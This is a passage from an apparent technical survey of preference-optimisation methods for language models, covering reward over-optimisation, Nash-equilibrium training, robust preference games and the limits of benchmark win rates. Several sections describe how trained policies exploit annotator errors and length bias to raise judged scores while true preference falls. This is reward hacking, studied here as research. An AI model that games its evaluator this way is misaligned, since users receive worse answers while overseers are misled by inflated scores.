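| 0.1 | 68.1% | 55.4% |
| 0.05 | 83.4% | 31.3% |
| 0.01 | 89.6% | 20.3% |

At first both win rates rise, because the policy drops the mediocre response. Then the policy shifts to the bad response, and the win rate judged by people falls sharply while the one judged by the annotator keeps rising. The INPO and SPPO experiments set $\eta$ to 0.005 and 0.001, both smaller than any value in the table. An implementation that stops well short of its update target could therefore be safer than an exact one.

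This problem is well known for reward models. In 2022, Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised the smaller models harder, the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the change in gold reward followed

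$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta' d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta'\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are fitted constants that differ between the two formulas. The first describes picking the best of $n$ samples, and its gain disappears at twice the distance of the peak. The second describes reinforcement learning, where the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with DPO and related losses, sometimes before training had finished one pass over the data. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even without a separate reward model.

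Seeking an equilibrium doesn't remove it either. In the example above, the annotator's preferences make the bad response a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always gives it. Best-of-Nash, from Hosseini and colleagues, would give it whenever it was among the samples, which happens 8% of the time with eight samples and 47% with 64. Their error bound multiplies the annotator's average error by coverage because an error on a rare response hardly affects the average but can determine the equilibrium.

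Real preference games show signs of this. Munos and colleagues' self-play model beat RLHF easily when judged by the annotator used in its training, but not when judged by PaLM 2. Both judges were language models, so the result doesn't directly measure human preferences.

A length bias like GPT-4o's is more dangerous in training than random errors of the same size. Random errors partly cancel over many comparisons, but the policy can exploit a consistent preference for length by writing longer answers. This may partly explain why answers grew so much longer under DNO-Prct.

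### Games with uncertain preferences

Ahmed and colleagues try to make the equilibrium less dependent on small annotator errors. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\pi'}\;\min_{\mathcal{P}'\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathcal{P}'_\beta(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ contains every preference function within a certain divergence $\rho$ of the annotator's. The adversary chooses both an opponent and the least favourable preferences in this set. If people's true preferences lie in the set, the result gives a guaranteed minimum for the game's value. The exact problem is hard to solve, so Ahmed and colleagues optimise a lower bound and prove that the average of the policies converges for a finite list of responses.

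The first tests used games with three responses in a cycle, where one preference had a margin of 1.5 to 4 percentage points and the other two had margins of 25 to 40. A small annotator error could reverse the narrow preference. With $\rho=0.2$, the ordinary equilibrium's worst-case value was about 0.032 below the best possible, compared with 0.0014 for the robust policy. When the actual uncertainty was small, the policy trained with $\rho=0.4$ was too cautious and did worse than the ordinary one.

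For language models, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, with PairRM as the annotator. Three judges not used in training compared it with Nash-MD-PG. The robust model won 57.7% to 73.2% of comparisons in five of six tests, and 49.2% in the other. This is encouraging evidence that the method carries over to other judges. But the experiment also replaced Nash-MD-PG's mixture opponent with a trained one, so the gain may not come entirely from the uncertainty set.

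Such a set protects only against errors that fit inside it. In the example with the bad response, correcting the annotator's two wrong preferences would require a divergence of about 2.7, whereas Ahmed and colleagues used values of 0.01 and 0.05 for their language models. A much larger set would include the correct preferences, but also many false ones, so the policy would have to hedge against errors the annotator doesn't make.

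### Are benchmark gains what users need?

A developer might reply that this matters little if the answers improve, because users want helpful responses and don't train opponents against their chatbot. The 95.0% correlation that Xu and colleagues found also suggests that comparisons with a single baseline can rank ordinary models much as people do. If cycles are as weak as the Arena data suggest, a policy that people usually prefer may be close enough to the equilibrium.

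This is a good argument for using the resulting models, but a ranking that works for ordinary models can fail for one trained to score well with the judge or a closely related model. Human votes avoid that problem but still don't measure exploitability, because Arena, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, fits one Bradley–Terry score to each model and assumes unbiased sampling of the comparisons.

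Benchmark gains also don't show where an improvement came from. Tsai and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 44.7% on AlpacaEval with SimPO, compared with 34.4% for the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. SimPO is an offline method that doesn't seek an equilibrium, so a high score doesn't require seeking one.

An average win rate also doesn't show whose preferences a model satisfies. A model can score 60% by pleasing the same 60% of people on every prompt, or by pleasing everyone on 60% of prompts. One reason to use a general preference function is to respect a diverse population, but AlpacaEval uses a single judge, so it can't distinguish these two cases.
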